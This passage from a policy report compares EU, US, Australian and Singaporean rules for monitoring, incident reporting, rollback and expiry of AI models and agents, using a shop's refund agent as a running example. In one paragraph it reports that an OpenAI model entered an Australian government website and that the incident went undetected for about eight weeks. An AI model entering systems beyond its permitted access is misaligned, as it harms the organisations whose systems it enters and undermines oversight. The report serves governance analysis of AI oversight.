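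- **Monitoring (Measure 3.5).** Developers collect information on what a model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. They also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model.
- **Decision to proceed (Measure 4.2).** Developers continue with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding.
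- **Updates (Measure 7.6).** Developers update the Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Examples include further training, new tools, new uses and serious incidents.

If the developer deliberately changes a released model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before putting the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer must send each update to the AI Office within five business days after the update is confirmed.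 If it is acting in good faith, it can take up to 15 more business days, as long as it sends an interim report without delay.

The six-month limit works as a review date rather than an expiry date, because a late report does not automatically take the model off the market. The chapter also requires each report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. This list resembles the invalidation list in an Agent Reliability Profile. But the developer writes the list, sets the level of acceptable risk and decides whether the model has reached that level, so it could set a weak standard and still formally comply with the code.

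The chapter covers models, not whole agents. Developers should consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it, and must monitor the model inside any products they run themselves, such as their own coding agents. The code does not require anyone to check whether a retailer's refund agent follows the refund policy.

Deadlines for incident reports are similar to those in the AI Act:

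| Event | Model developers under the code | Providers of high-risk systems under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the code, the developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The developer keeps the documentation for at least five years.

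The code's deadlines begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they do not limit how long detection can take. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its model had entered an Australian government website, and about four more to notify the government. If a similar intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, the developer would have to make its first report within five days of learning of its model's involvement, but the eight weeks before that would break no deadline. The report would go to regulators, and the code's timetable does not require the developer to warn the organisation whose system the model had entered.

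### The United States

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) regards the result as licensing in practice, though it reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

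Export controls are binding and can take effect within hours, but they govern who may receive a technology and don't require a developer to monitor its model. They also wouldn't help a customer whose agent had paid the wrong person. A developer can't base a stop condition on them unless it knows what would lead the government to act. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information on the voluntary framework.

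Federal agencies have clearer duties for the AI they use. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. That would include an agent that decided benefit claims but not one that gave out office opening hours.

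For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the context in which people use it. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless they have a waiver. These are among the few binding rules that apply directly to an organisation running an agent, but each agency chooses its own thresholds and retesting intervals.

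US regulators have long issued guidance on how banks should test and monitor the models they rely on, such as those that estimate credit risk. The April 2026 version, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, as Hsu and colleagues point out. Hsu formerly led one of the agencies that supervise US banks. Banks must still manage risk and comply with consumer law, but the exclusion leaves them and their examiners without a shared method for judging an agent.

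Rules for models that produce a number would fit agents badly and could become outdated quickly, which is a reason to leave agents out of them. But Hsu and colleagues expect that if an agent causes serious harm at a bank before a shared framework exists, regulators will respond with blunt measures that also block useful agents.

Congress may add duties for developers. As of 4 December 2026, it was considering the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would let the government block dangerous frontier models, but none is law.

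### Australian and Singaporean guidance

*Statement 36*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, gives government agencies unusually specific advice on rollback. Its criteria are recommendations ("should") rather than requirements. Agencies should have a strategy for rollout and rollback that protects data, and should run health checks before sending traffic to a new version. If a predefined critical failure occurs, the system should return automatically to the last stable version. For any other failure, a person should analyse the problem and decide what to do.

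This division makes sense for agents. Automatic rollback suits failures that a machine can detect with certainty, such as a completed refund above the limit, while a person needs to find the cause of a rise in complaints. But the health checks come from ordinary software. They show whether a service has started and is ready for requests, so an agent can pass them all while paying the wrong customers.

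Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make named people accountable, and have a person approve significant or irreversible actions. It also recommends gradual rollout and continued monitoring. It is more relevant than the EU code to a company with a refund agent, because it addresses those who deploy agents as well as those who build them. But its advice is general and meant for many industries, so it doesn't set specific limits, such as how many wrong refunds a shop should accept.

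### What remains for the refund agent's owner

Suppose the shop with the refund agent sells to customers in the EU. Since August 2026, the agent has had to make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Under ordinary law, the shop also owes customers the refunds they are entitled to, whether a person or the agent handles the request. If the agent discloses a customer's address, data-protection law generally requires the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

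None of these rules requires the shop to have a stop condition or an expiry date for its agent. Even the stricter rules that do not apply to it would leave the main decisions open:

| Decision | Closest official rule | What the shop must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for stopping | EU deployers of high-risk systems suspend use when they have reason to consider that there is a risk | Whether one over-limit refund or four wrong decisions in 100 is enough |
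| Detection delay | EU reporting deadlines start once a company is aware of the incident | How quickly an alert must reach the duty manager, such as within 3.5 hours |
| Rollback | Australian agencies should return to the last stable version | Which version lacks the fault, what to restore with it, and who recovers wrong payments |
| Expiry | Developers under the EU code update reports on their most capable models every six months | When the agent loses permission to run, and which changes end it sooner |

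A law could hardly set the same stopping thresholds and retesting intervals for everyone. Stopping an agent after one wrong payment makes sense for bank transfers, but would shut down a shop's agent over a £5 error. A single retesting interval would make some companies test too often and others too rarely.

A law could require each company to set its own thresholds and write them down before release. An inspector could then check whether the company had followed them, without deciding the right threshold. The EU code already does something similar for models by making developers list the conditions that would undermine their safety argument. The Commission could include fields for thresholds, detection delay and expiry in the monitoring template it is due to produce by September 2027. Providers could ignore a voluntary template, and the shop's agent would remain outside the high-risk rules,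 but its owner could still fill in the template.
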